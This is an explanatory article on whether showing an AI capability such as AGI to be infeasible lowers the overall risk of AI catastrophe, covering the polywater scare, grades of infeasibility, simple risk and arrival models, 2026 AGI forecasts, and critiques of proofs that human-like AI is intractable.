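# Infeasible AI capabilities and their effect on AI risk

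## The argument and what "infeasible" means

Arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually rest on a dangerous capability, which is something an AI system could do that would make the catastrophe possible or much more likely. Examples include inventing a weapon that kills everyone, or the system repeatedly improving its own design without human help. Some critics reply that the capability is infeasible, meaning that nobody will ever build a system that has it, no matter how much they spend. If they are right, one feared catastrophe is ruled out, but it is harder to determine how much this lowers the overall risk.

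Most of this literature is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but definitions vary. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI systems merely hold political control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the term more loosely to include events that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but fall short of extinction. Because these definitions cover different outcomes, a probability estimate for one can't be used for the other.

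The two capabilities discussed most often are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost all areas. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses a weaker standard for "superhuman" AI, which need only be somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A proof that nothing could greatly exceed human performance would therefore not rule out Grace's superhuman systems.

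### Polywater

People have feared things that turned out not to exist, and polywater is an unusually clear example from chemistry. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, at a technological institute in Kostroma, Russia, condensed water vapour in a hair-thin glass tube and sealed it. Some weeks later he found that the liquid had separated into two parts, the lower one denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who directed the Institute of Physical Chemistry in Moscow, gradually absorbed the work into his own. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), Deryagin's team reported that the substance froze at about −40°F and boiled near 400°F. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland and three co-workers published a spectrum in *Science* that matched no known substance. They suggested that the water molecules had linked up into a polymer, and called it polywater.

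That October Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, warned in a letter to *Nature* that if polywater could grow at the expense of ordinary water in the environment, it might convert the Earth's water and leave the planet "a reasonable facsimile of Venus". Donahoe called the polymer "the most dangerous material on earth" and asked scientists to treat it as a deadly virus until someone had established its safety. (Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* includes "(potentially)" before "the most dangerous material on earth", which other extracts lack.) Donahoe treated polywater's existence as a reason to think it dangerous. In passages reprinted in *Fame and Shame* (2012), a University of Miami chemistry lecture, Donahoe writes that anyone "convinced of the existence of polywater" should be hard to persuade that it is harmless,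 or at least that this was so in Donahoe's own case.

Others were calmer. Lippincott thought the danger slight but advised care, as Time's *Unnatural Water* reported when the world's entire supply of polywater would have filled little more than a thimble. A chemist named Hildebrand pointed out that water had been in contact with silica, the main ingredient of glass, for millions of years. If silica turned water into polywater, he argued, there should be no ordinary water left. *Polywater*, a review for Canada's environment department by Manning, Adams and colleagues (1972), records Hildebrand's remark and classes Donahoe's letter as science fiction.

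Experiments then linked polywater's apparent properties to impurities. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs found that sweat wrung from a T-shirt had a spectrum that matched polywater's. Manning and colleagues prepared their own anomalous water and concluded that it was mainly a solution of silicic acid. In 1973 Deryagin and a colleague withdrew the original claim, having found no sample that was both anomalous and free of impurities. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* adds that Deryagin's group had detected silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest material.

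### The argument in four steps

The polywater scare ended with an argument that many people now apply to AI. Let C stand for a dangerous capability and K for the catastrophe people fear from it.

1. K can happen only if someone builds an AI system with capability C.
2. Nobody can build such a system, at any level of investment.
3. So K will not happen.
4. So the total risk of catastrophe is lower.

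Landgrebe and Smith (2026) come close to making this argument in full in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that AGI is mathematically impossible and dismiss as hyperbole the fear that humanity is building the tools of its own destruction. The book they are defending is subtitled *AI without fear*. The usual case for AI risk is open to this attack. Cappelen and colleagues reduce that case to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If such systems are infeasible, the first premise is false. Grace's longer version starts with the condition "If superhuman AI systems are built", so its conclusion doesn't follow if nobody can build them.

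Statement 3 follows from 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it must deny one of the premises. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to the policy writer Dean Ball, denies premise 1 for the case of superintelligence, arguing that an AI system would not have to be omnipotent, or even superintelligent, to disempower humanity. Premise 2 is a scientific claim, which evidence can support or undermine.

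The step from 3 to 4 is weaker, because 4 can be false even if all the earlier statements are true. The total risk covers every way things could go catastrophically wrong, and statement 3 concerns only one of them. The argument also needs the premise, which people seldom state, that the other dangers do not grow when K is removed, or at least grow by less than K's share of the total.

That might not hold, for ordinary reasons. A group that wanted to use C to do enormous harm could look for another way to do it, which is called substitution. Governments that had been watching AI closely because of K might stop. C might also have done some good. One of the sceptical replies that Nielsen collects in the 2025 talk is the hope that humanity will contain engineered pandemics partly because it will have superintelligence to help. If superintelligence is impossible, that help won't be available,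 but someone may still be able to release an engineered pathogen.

### Lower than what?

Statement 4 is a comparison, and there are two quite different comparisons it could be making.

One comparison is between two worlds that are as similar as they can be, except that capability C is possible in one and impossible in the other. The question is which world has the higher chance of catastrophe. It has an answer even if nobody in either world knows anything about C.

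The other comparison is between an observer's estimates of the total risk before and after seeing a convincing proof that C is impossible. The first estimate reflects the observer's uncertainty about whether C is possible. After seeing the proof, the observer lowers the estimate, although the world itself has not changed.

In 1973 the *Sydney Morning Herald* wrote that the end of polywater could "be received with considerable relief" (quoted in Atlas Obscura). The relief made sense because people had lowered their estimate of the danger. But polywater had not endangered the oceans in 1969 either, and Rousseau's experiment with sweat did not make them any safer. Ozone depletion was different. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) recalls it as a worry that the Montreal Protocol largely dealt with. That danger was real, and it would have kept growing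 if governments had not agreed to act.

The infeasibility of an AI capability, like that of polywater, is a fact to discover, and nobody can bring it about as a safety measure. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen illustrates this by setting AI aside and imagining asking an all-knowing oracle questions such as whether there is a simple recipe by which a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could destroy the world. The answer depends on the laws of physics and on existing technology. People can still ban research, guard a dangerous material, or build AI systems that refuse to assist. Cappelen and colleagues accordingly distinguish a "technical plateau", where scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, from a ban that humanity imposes on itself.

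The two comparisons can also differ because people who learn that a capability is infeasible usually learn why, and the reason may bear on other dangers. Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems, among which they include all organisms and all of inanimate nature. Someone persuaded by this argument would have to expect less of AI in many other areas too, and might lower their estimate of AI risk by more than the loss of AGI alone would justify. Someone who learned that AGI was impossible for a much narrower reason would have no grounds for this larger reduction.

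### Grades of infeasibility

People use "it can't be done" to make at least four different claims, including that something is logically impossible and that it is merely expensive.

A capability is infeasible in principle when it is impossible under the laws of logic, physics or computation, so that no amount of money, time or talent could achieve it. The textbook example is solving the halting problem, which means determining, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this, so no AI system can either. Nielsen lists the halting problem and the laws of physics among the limits that would probably constrain even a superintelligence.

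AGI is a far more contested candidate. Landgrebe and Smith put it in this grade, calling it "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. Their claim is "modal and universal", covering every machine that anyone will ever make. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for a system of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles that constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They do not claim that the workings of a brain would be uncomputable once known. Towards the end they call the problem "in-practice unobtainability", which suggests a practical obstacle. They would presumably answer that the mathematics for such models does not exist and that more computing power will not supply it, which would make the obstacle one of principle. But a reader has to grade the obstacle they argue for, which can be weaker than the one in the title.

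Polywater also falls short of this grade. The chemists showed that particular samples were dirty water, not that no form of water could behave as Donahoe feared. The broader argument, close to Hildebrand's, is that a seed crystal able to convert the oceans would have formed by chance long ago. Nielsen considers this argument in discussing ice-nine, the ocean-freezing ice of Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, and finds it only somewhat reassuring. It makes an accident unlikely but does little to rule out deliberate design, since even a moderately complicated arrangement of molecules is very unlikely ever to have occurred on Earth by chance.

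Something is infeasible in practice if it is physically possible but would take more money or effort than anyone will spend. Suppose an AI system tries to read an encrypted message by testing every possible 128-bit key. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, so at a billion billion keys a second the full search would take around ten trillion years. A faster computer is logically possible, but nobody is going to build one fast enough. This grade of infeasibility depends on the method used and its price, and both can change. A flaw in the cipher could make the search unnecessary. Prices also fall. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, took a large team and a great deal of money, and Nielsen observed in 2023 that within a few years small open-source groups were getting better results on modest budgets.

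A capability can also be infeasible by a date, meaning that nobody can achieve it before a stated year, though perhaps somebody will later. "No AGI before 2040" is an example. Such claims belong with timelines, which are forecasts of when a capability will arrive, usually given as a probability for each date. Cappelen and colleagues consider two familiar reasons to doubt AGI: larger language models will not learn to plan, and developers will run short of human data to train them on. They respond that these doubts may have more to do with the next few decades than with the next few millennia, which is the period they are asking about.

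The most modest claim is that a particular current system cannot do something. According to Landgrebe and Smith, leading models scored roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, when it came out in 2025. That score describes only those models in that year. When somebody uses test results to show that a particular system cannot do a dangerous thing, the results are inability evidence, and they don't apply to later systems. Landgrebe and Smith think that popular benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do, but they grant that faults in particular tests are "contingent and particular" and cannot establish that AGI is impossible.

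Premise 2 of the argument includes the words "at any level of investment", which only infeasibility in principle satisfies. If a capability is infeasible in practice, by definition some level of investment would achieve it, and the premise becomes a prediction about how much people will spend. If the capability is infeasible by 2040, statement 3 becomes the weaker claim that K will not happen before 2040. One present system's failure is almost no evidence about what the next system can do, and that system may already be in training.

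"Investment" has to cover more than money here. Nielsen points out that some knowledge depends on historical accidents, such as how the human body evolved, and that even a perfect theory and unlimited computing power would not replace the experiments needed to discover it. An experiment that takes twenty years may take twenty years on any budget. So a capability may be coming even if no sum of money could produce it by 2040. To support the argument, premise 2 has to mean that even unlimited time, talent and funds would not produce the capability.

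### The basic formula

An observer who is unsure whether C is feasible can combine the possibilities as follows:

total risk = P(feasible) × conditional risk + P(infeasible) × residual risk

P(feasible) is the probability that C is feasible, and P(infeasible) is 1 − P(feasible). The conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if C is feasible, and the residual risk is the probability of catastrophe if C is infeasible. All the figures must refer to the same period and definition of catastrophe.

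Take some purely illustrative numbers. The observer thinks it 80% likely that C is feasible, puts the conditional risk at 10%, and puts the residual risk at 2%. Then

total risk = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8% + 0.4% = 8.4%.

Now a proof that C is infeasible in principle convinces the observer completely. P(feasible) becomes 0, P(infeasible) becomes 1, and the total falls to 2%. It does not fall to zero, because the 2% was never about C. (Complete conviction is generous to the proof, since impossibility arguments can be flawed.)

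The 10% is the whole risk in a world where C is feasible, including dangers that don't come from C, so the 10% and the 2% don't divide the risk into a part from C and a part from everything else. C could also be feasible without ever being built. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways for humanity to survive even if there is no scientific barrier: humanity may ban the research, the powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals. The 10% already takes the chances of all three into account.

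The numbers also show how far apart the two meanings of "lower" can be. Between a world where C is feasible and a world where it is not, the difference is 10% − 2%, or 8 percentage points. The observer's estimate moves from 8.4% to 2%, which is 6.4 points. In general the estimate falls by

P(feasible) × (conditional risk − residual risk),

here 0.8 × 8 points. Somebody who had given C only a 10% chance of being feasible would have started at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%, and the same proof would lower that estimate by just 0.8 points. A sceptic has already taken most of the credit for infeasibility before the proof arrives.

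Nielsen dislikes single figures for the "probability of doom", having heard people at AI companies quote them fatalistically, as if their own choices had no effect on the outcome. Splitting the total partly answers this complaint by separating what choices can affect from what they can't. When infeasible means infeasible in principle, P(feasible) reflects the observer's uncertainty about a fixed fact, which no policy will change. The conditional and residual risks depend on people's choices, both before and after they learn whether the capability is feasible.

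In the arithmetic, the argument's weak step is the assumption that the residual risk is smaller than the conditional risk. The estimate falls only if this is true. Suppose that without C, other dangers would grow through substitution or neglect until the residual risk reached 12%. The observer's total estimate would then be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 12% = 10.4% before the proof and 12% after it.

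## Deciding whether the claim is "never" or "not yet"

The residual risk in the formula assumes that no AI system will ever reach C. If C is only delayed, the conditional risk applies once a system reaches it. So anyone who hears that a capability is infeasible needs to find out whether the speaker means "never" or "not yet."

A ceiling removes a route, meaning a causal path by which AI could bring about a catastrophe, while a delay only postpones it. Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if it arrives in 2030, and that a scientific obstacle delays it until 2050. The risk from C before 2040 disappears. The risk over the whole future is still 10% if people do nothing with the extra twenty years, but it might be 4% if they spend the time learning how to control such systems.

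Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar point about deliberate slowdowns. Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, and that developers without enough time to make each new generation of systems safe will fail, even if AI does most of the research. The argument also applies to slowdowns caused by technical obstacles, except that nobody has planned how to use those. Carlsmith also worries about "overhangs", in which AI progress builds up and then hits a society that has had no chance to adapt. A technical obstacle could produce one too. If computing power keeps getting cheaper while the field lacks one necessary idea, a great deal of hardware will be ready to run it when someone finds it.

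People who mistake a delay for a ceiling will probably waste it, since they'll see nothing to prepare for.

### The technological completion conjecture

The best-known general argument against "never" is the technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

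The idea behind it is that research priorities affect when a capability arrives more than whether it does. If nobody funds the direct approach to a capability, people may still reach it indirectly, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct approach easy enough for a tiny effort to succeed.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop even with indefinitely long effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though other research continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop, in which case the conjecture predicts nothing.

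This leaves a sceptic who says "never" with few options. The most direct is to argue, as Landgrebe and Smith do, that AGI is impossible, and the conjecture has no bearing on that. Other sceptics would have to argue that C is possible but will always be too hard to achieve, that humanity will leave it alone forever, or that science will end first. Showing that today's methods are too weak or too expensive isn't enough, because the conjecture is about capabilities, which some other technology might provide.

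A sceptic could also deny that C is an "important basic" capability. A common restatement of the conjecture omits this qualification. The entry *Technological completion conjecture*, on a wiki for the effective altruism community, covers all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A single useless capability that was physically possible but never developed would refute this much stronger claim.

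Bostrom's conjecture gives a reason to keep the probability of a ceiling close to the probability that C is infeasible in principle, but no reason to expect C soon. It sets no deadline, so no record of failure could refute it. Bostrom also allows that a reader might find the underlying idea plausible without thinking it strictly true.

### A model of ceilings and delays

A simple model keeps the two possibilities apart. Let q be the probability of a permanent ceiling, and let h be the yearly rate at which C arrives if there is no ceiling. Then the probability that C arrives within T years is

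P(arrival by T) = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−hT)).

The first factor is the chance that C can arrive at all. The second is the chance that, if it can, it arrives within T years, assuming a steady rate h. With illustrative values of q = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the probability of arrival is 51% within 10 years and 76% within 30, and it never exceeds 80%.

In this model a delay means a lower h, and a stronger case for a ceiling means a higher q. The two have quite different effects over time (all figures illustrative):

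| Assumption | Arrival within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values (q = 0.2, h = 0.1) | 51% | 76% | 80% |
| Half the arrival rate (q = 0.2, h = 0.05) | 31% | 62% | 79% |
| A likelier ceiling (q = 0.6, h = 0.1) | 25% | 38% | 40% |

The delay and the higher probability of a ceiling have similar effects on the chance that the capability arrives within ten years. Over a century, the delay makes almost no difference to that chance, while the higher probability of a ceiling halves it.

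The model also shows how much an observer should learn from failure. By Bayes' rule, if C has not arrived after T years,

P(ceiling) = q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−hT)).

Ten years of failure raise the probability of a ceiling from 20% to about 40%, and thirty years raise it to about 83%. But after the first ten years, the chance that C arrives in the next ten is still 38%, down from 51% at the start.

These updates favour the sceptic too much, because the model allows only two possibilities, either a ceiling or a steady rate of 10% a year. C might instead be possible but very hard. Suppose the observer starts with a 20% chance of a ceiling, a 40% chance that the rate is 10% a year and a 40% chance that it is only 1% a year. After thirty years of failure, the probability of a ceiling rises to just 39%, while the slow rate rises to 57% and the fast rate falls to 4%. A long run of failure is good evidence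 that C will not arrive soon, but much weaker evidence that it never will.

Years are also a poor measure of effort. If investment is growing fast, the observer should replace T with the total effort so far. Suppose effort doubles every year and its ten-year total is the same as at the steady rate, so that ten years of failure again raise the probability of a ceiling from 20% to 40%. The first five years contain only 3% of that effort, so failure in those years barely changes the probability. Years eleven and twelve together contain three times as much effort as the first ten. If attempts in those years fail too, the probability of a ceiling rises to about 93%. An observer who counted years at the steady rate would put it at 45%.

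AI researchers' failure to build AGI in the second half of the twentieth century is weak evidence that AGI is infeasible, because they had so few resources. Failure during a few more years of very heavy spending would be much stronger evidence, though diminishing returns to AI research would weaken it somewhat. The effort also has to be aimed at the capability in question. Spending billions to serve chatbots to more customers doesn't test whether AI can do something else.

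### AGI timelines in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 put AGI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. About 1,900 people have answered Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the views of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

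| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, late 2026 | A single system meets several criteria, one of them a two-hour Turing test with judges trying hard to unmask it | April 2030 |
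| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

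The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they think only 80% likely. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50%, though only roughly, because multiplying two group medians does not give exactly what any one member believes. The 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 includes both a permanent ceiling and a later arrival, so the typical expert's q can't be much above 20% and could be a good deal lower.

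In the arrival model, the experts' answers correspond to a rate of about 3% a year if there is no ceiling, and the Metaculus date to at least 20% a year. The forecasters therefore disagree mostly about the rate, h, and hardly any of them predict "never".

Some widely quoted figures are older or vaguer. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey the year before. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, so changing the question moved the answer by almost seventy years. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score that prediction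 a year from now.

The forecast dates also change. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, recorded a Metaculus estimate of 2032 in January 2024. The estimate had moved to October 2033 by October 2025, then moved to November 2030 during 2026 and to April 2030 by the end of that year.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each) in about 2054. The median expert in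 *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026.

It's less clear what success in mathematics implies about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores reveal about progress towards AGI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers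 rejected the papers.

Lifland and colleagues put most weight on a different kind of evidence, an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Their dates depend heavily on METR's estimate and assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

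### A 2023 forecast of "not by 2043"

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes one of the most detailed cases for a delay. It counts AGI as transformative only if it can do nearly any human task for no more than $25 an hour, which excludes superhuman systems that cost more and cheap systems with uneven abilities.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed. It gives 60% for discovering suitable algorithms, 40% for finding a way to train them fast enough, 16% for getting running costs low enough, 46% for massively expanding chip and power production, and 70% for avoiding derailment by war. These five probabilities multiply to 1.2%, and the other five bring the total down to 0.4%.

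Many readers objected that the steps were correlated. For example, cheap AI would encourage companies to build more chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that they had allowed for this. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, so multiplying is valid if each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. They estimated 46% for chips on that condition, and would have given a much lower figure without it.

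This is a good answer if the conditional figures are right, but they are hard to estimate. One reader pointed out that a war over Taiwan would matter less if chip production had already expanded enormously, as an earlier step assumed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of chip factories. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, could not tell what event the 70% for war referred to. A war would presumably delay AGI without making it impossible, and how much the delay matters depends on how close to 2043 AGI would otherwise have arrived.

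Another objection is that some steps may not be necessary. In the discussion that followed the essay, a critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its average by requiring each quantity to exceed its own average. This gives one in thirty-two instead of the correct one half, because it ignores every case in which a high value makes up for a low one. Similarly, very efficient software could make up for a shortage of chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied making this mistake and again cited their conditional probabilities. Conditional probabilities account for correlation between steps, but they don't help if AGI can succeed without one of the steps. The critic withdrew part of the complaint after finding that the essay discussed algorithms much more efficient than the brain.

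The first two steps look much more likely in late 2026 than they did in 2023. Nobody has yet shown algorithms that can learn nearly any human task, and Kapoor and colleagues' rejected papers are evidence that something is still missing. But a 60% chance by 2043 looks low when Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI would have to learn many jobs through slow, expensive experience in the real world. Their example was self-driving cars, which were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite huge investment. Kapoor and colleagues now describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, which weakens the example but doesn't show that the cars learned quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also mentioned that AI could get around the problem by first becoming excellent at AI research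 and then using that skill to learn everything else. This is close to what Lifland and colleagues now expect.

Even so, setting both steps to 100% would raise the total only from 0.4% to 1.7%. The 16% for running costs accounts for most of the remaining pessimism, and setting that to 100% as well would raise the total to about 10%. Nobody can settle the cost step until a system exists that can do nearly any job and has a price. The critic thought the cost step was the weakest part of the essay because it implied that an artificial neuron is millions of times less efficient than a biological one, when AI already matched people on many visual tasks.

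"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is not an argument for "never". Its 99.6% chance of no transformative AGI by 2043 is compatible with near certainty that it comes later, and one co-author wrote that there were no "insurmountable barriers" on training speed.

### Arrival and effects

Some of the ten steps concern whether a capability exists, and others concern whether it is cheap and plentiful enough to change the world. Sceptics often confuse these two questions. For example, someone might doubt that AI will transform medicine by 2035 without doubting what the technology will be able to do.

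Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan hold a "not yet" view. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. In their example, AI might greatly speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this as the start of an analysis, which can go on to ask how to make trials faster. If people can widen a bottleneck, it only delays the transformation, and the length of the delay depends partly on what they do.

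Events so far fit the distinction between when a capability arrives and when its effects appear. Within a couple of years, AI went from struggling with hard mathematics to solving long-standing open problems, yet Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment as of October 2026.

A lag between arrival and effects is easy to add to the model. Suppose C can do serious damage only after spreading through the economy for twenty years. With the earlier values of q = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the chance that C can do serious damage within 30 years is the chance that it arrives within the first 10, which is 51%, compared with 76% without the lag. The long-run chance is still 80%.

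Whether such a lag exists depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Slow adoption postpones a catastrophe that comes from people gradually handing over control of companies, armies and governments to AI. But slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers no protection against one group using one system to design a pathogen, because that group doesn't have to run a clinical trial first. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they want society to put much more work into resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm when prevention fails.

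## Checking proofs that a capability is impossible

Hardly any forecasters predict that an AI capability will never be achieved, but a few researchers say they have proved something close to that. A valid proof would be far stronger evidence than a forecast, because no later engineering could overturn it. But a proof establishes only its conclusion, which is often narrower than the paper's title or news headlines suggest.

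A reader who can't check every step can still find most of the problems that matter for AI risk by asking four things:

1. What do the key words mean inside the proof?
2. What exactly does the proof establish, once those meanings replace the words?
3. What does it assume, including conjectures that nobody has proved?
4. Is this the result the risk argument needs, namely that nobody can build a system with capability C at any level of investment?

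Another way to check a proof quickly is to replace the supposedly impossible capability with something people have already built. If the proof still works, it contains a mistake.

Turing's theorem about the halting problem is an easy first example to check. It implies that no program can find every bug in every other program. Its terms are exact, and its proof needs no unproved conjecture. But people who worry about AI cyberattacks are worried about a system that finds some serious flaws in bank and hospital software, as human hackers already do, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

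### The Ingenia theorem

The most ambitious proof aimed at AGI is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. A problem is intractable if no method solves it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a problem can still have solutions, and van Rooij and colleagues call this one "possible in principle but provably infeasible". The Dutch trade magazine Computable went further and said that there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level AGI through machine learning.

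The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any learning method, present or future. Each item of data pairs a situation, s, with something a human did in it, b. Ingenia can draw such pairs from a probability distribution D, and has to find a program that behaves at least slightly like the people. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning:

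*Given* a number K and a way of sampling from D, *find* a program of length at most K whose algorithm A satisfies, with probability at least δ(n),

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

n is the length of a situation written in binary, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation s. Picking behaviours at random scores |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program only has to beat that score by ε(n), and Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, random picking scores 1%, and a score a little above 1% counts as success.

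Van Rooij and colleagues set this bar very low on purpose. They reason that if even meeting it is intractable, the messier task that real engineers face must be at least as hard.

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample is now a string x of n bits with a one-bit label y. The solver can draw samples and has a number k, along with a promise that one of two things is true:

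- some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label perfectly, or
- no program of size at most k, however slow, predicts it with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. This is chance plus a negligible amount.

The solver has to decide which case holds. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very far apart. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

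Now suppose Ingenia had a polynomial-time method M for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Set K = k, treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run M on the samples.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat many times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

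If no small program beats chance, M can't produce one, so the answer is right. If a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a δ(n) probability of producing a program that beats chance, so repeated runs are unlikely to all fail. With δ(n) at 1%, the chance that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe that nothing can do this. If they are right, M doesn't exist, which is the conclusion of the Ingenia theorem.

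### A proof about arbitrary data

The steps are sound if M works on any data it is given. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, noticed that Ingenia only needed a method that works on human behaviour, which is what D describes in the story. The proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, including the strange ones behind Hirahara's result, and a method could learn from human data but fail completely on those. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) therefore argues that the theorem shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

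Guerzhoy then applies the replacement test. The proof uses no fact about human beings, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "classifying the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. The conclusion would then be that no one can tractably learn to classify ImageNet, but neural networks have been doing so since 2012.

Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish narrow tasks with a fixed set of possibilities, such as chess, from human cognition, which has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. That distinction might exclude Guerzhoy's ImageNet example from the theorem, since ImageNet is one fixed collection. It does not exclude Guerzhoy's second example, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint. That task makes sense for images of any size and is easy at every size, yet the proof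 would imply that it is intractable too.

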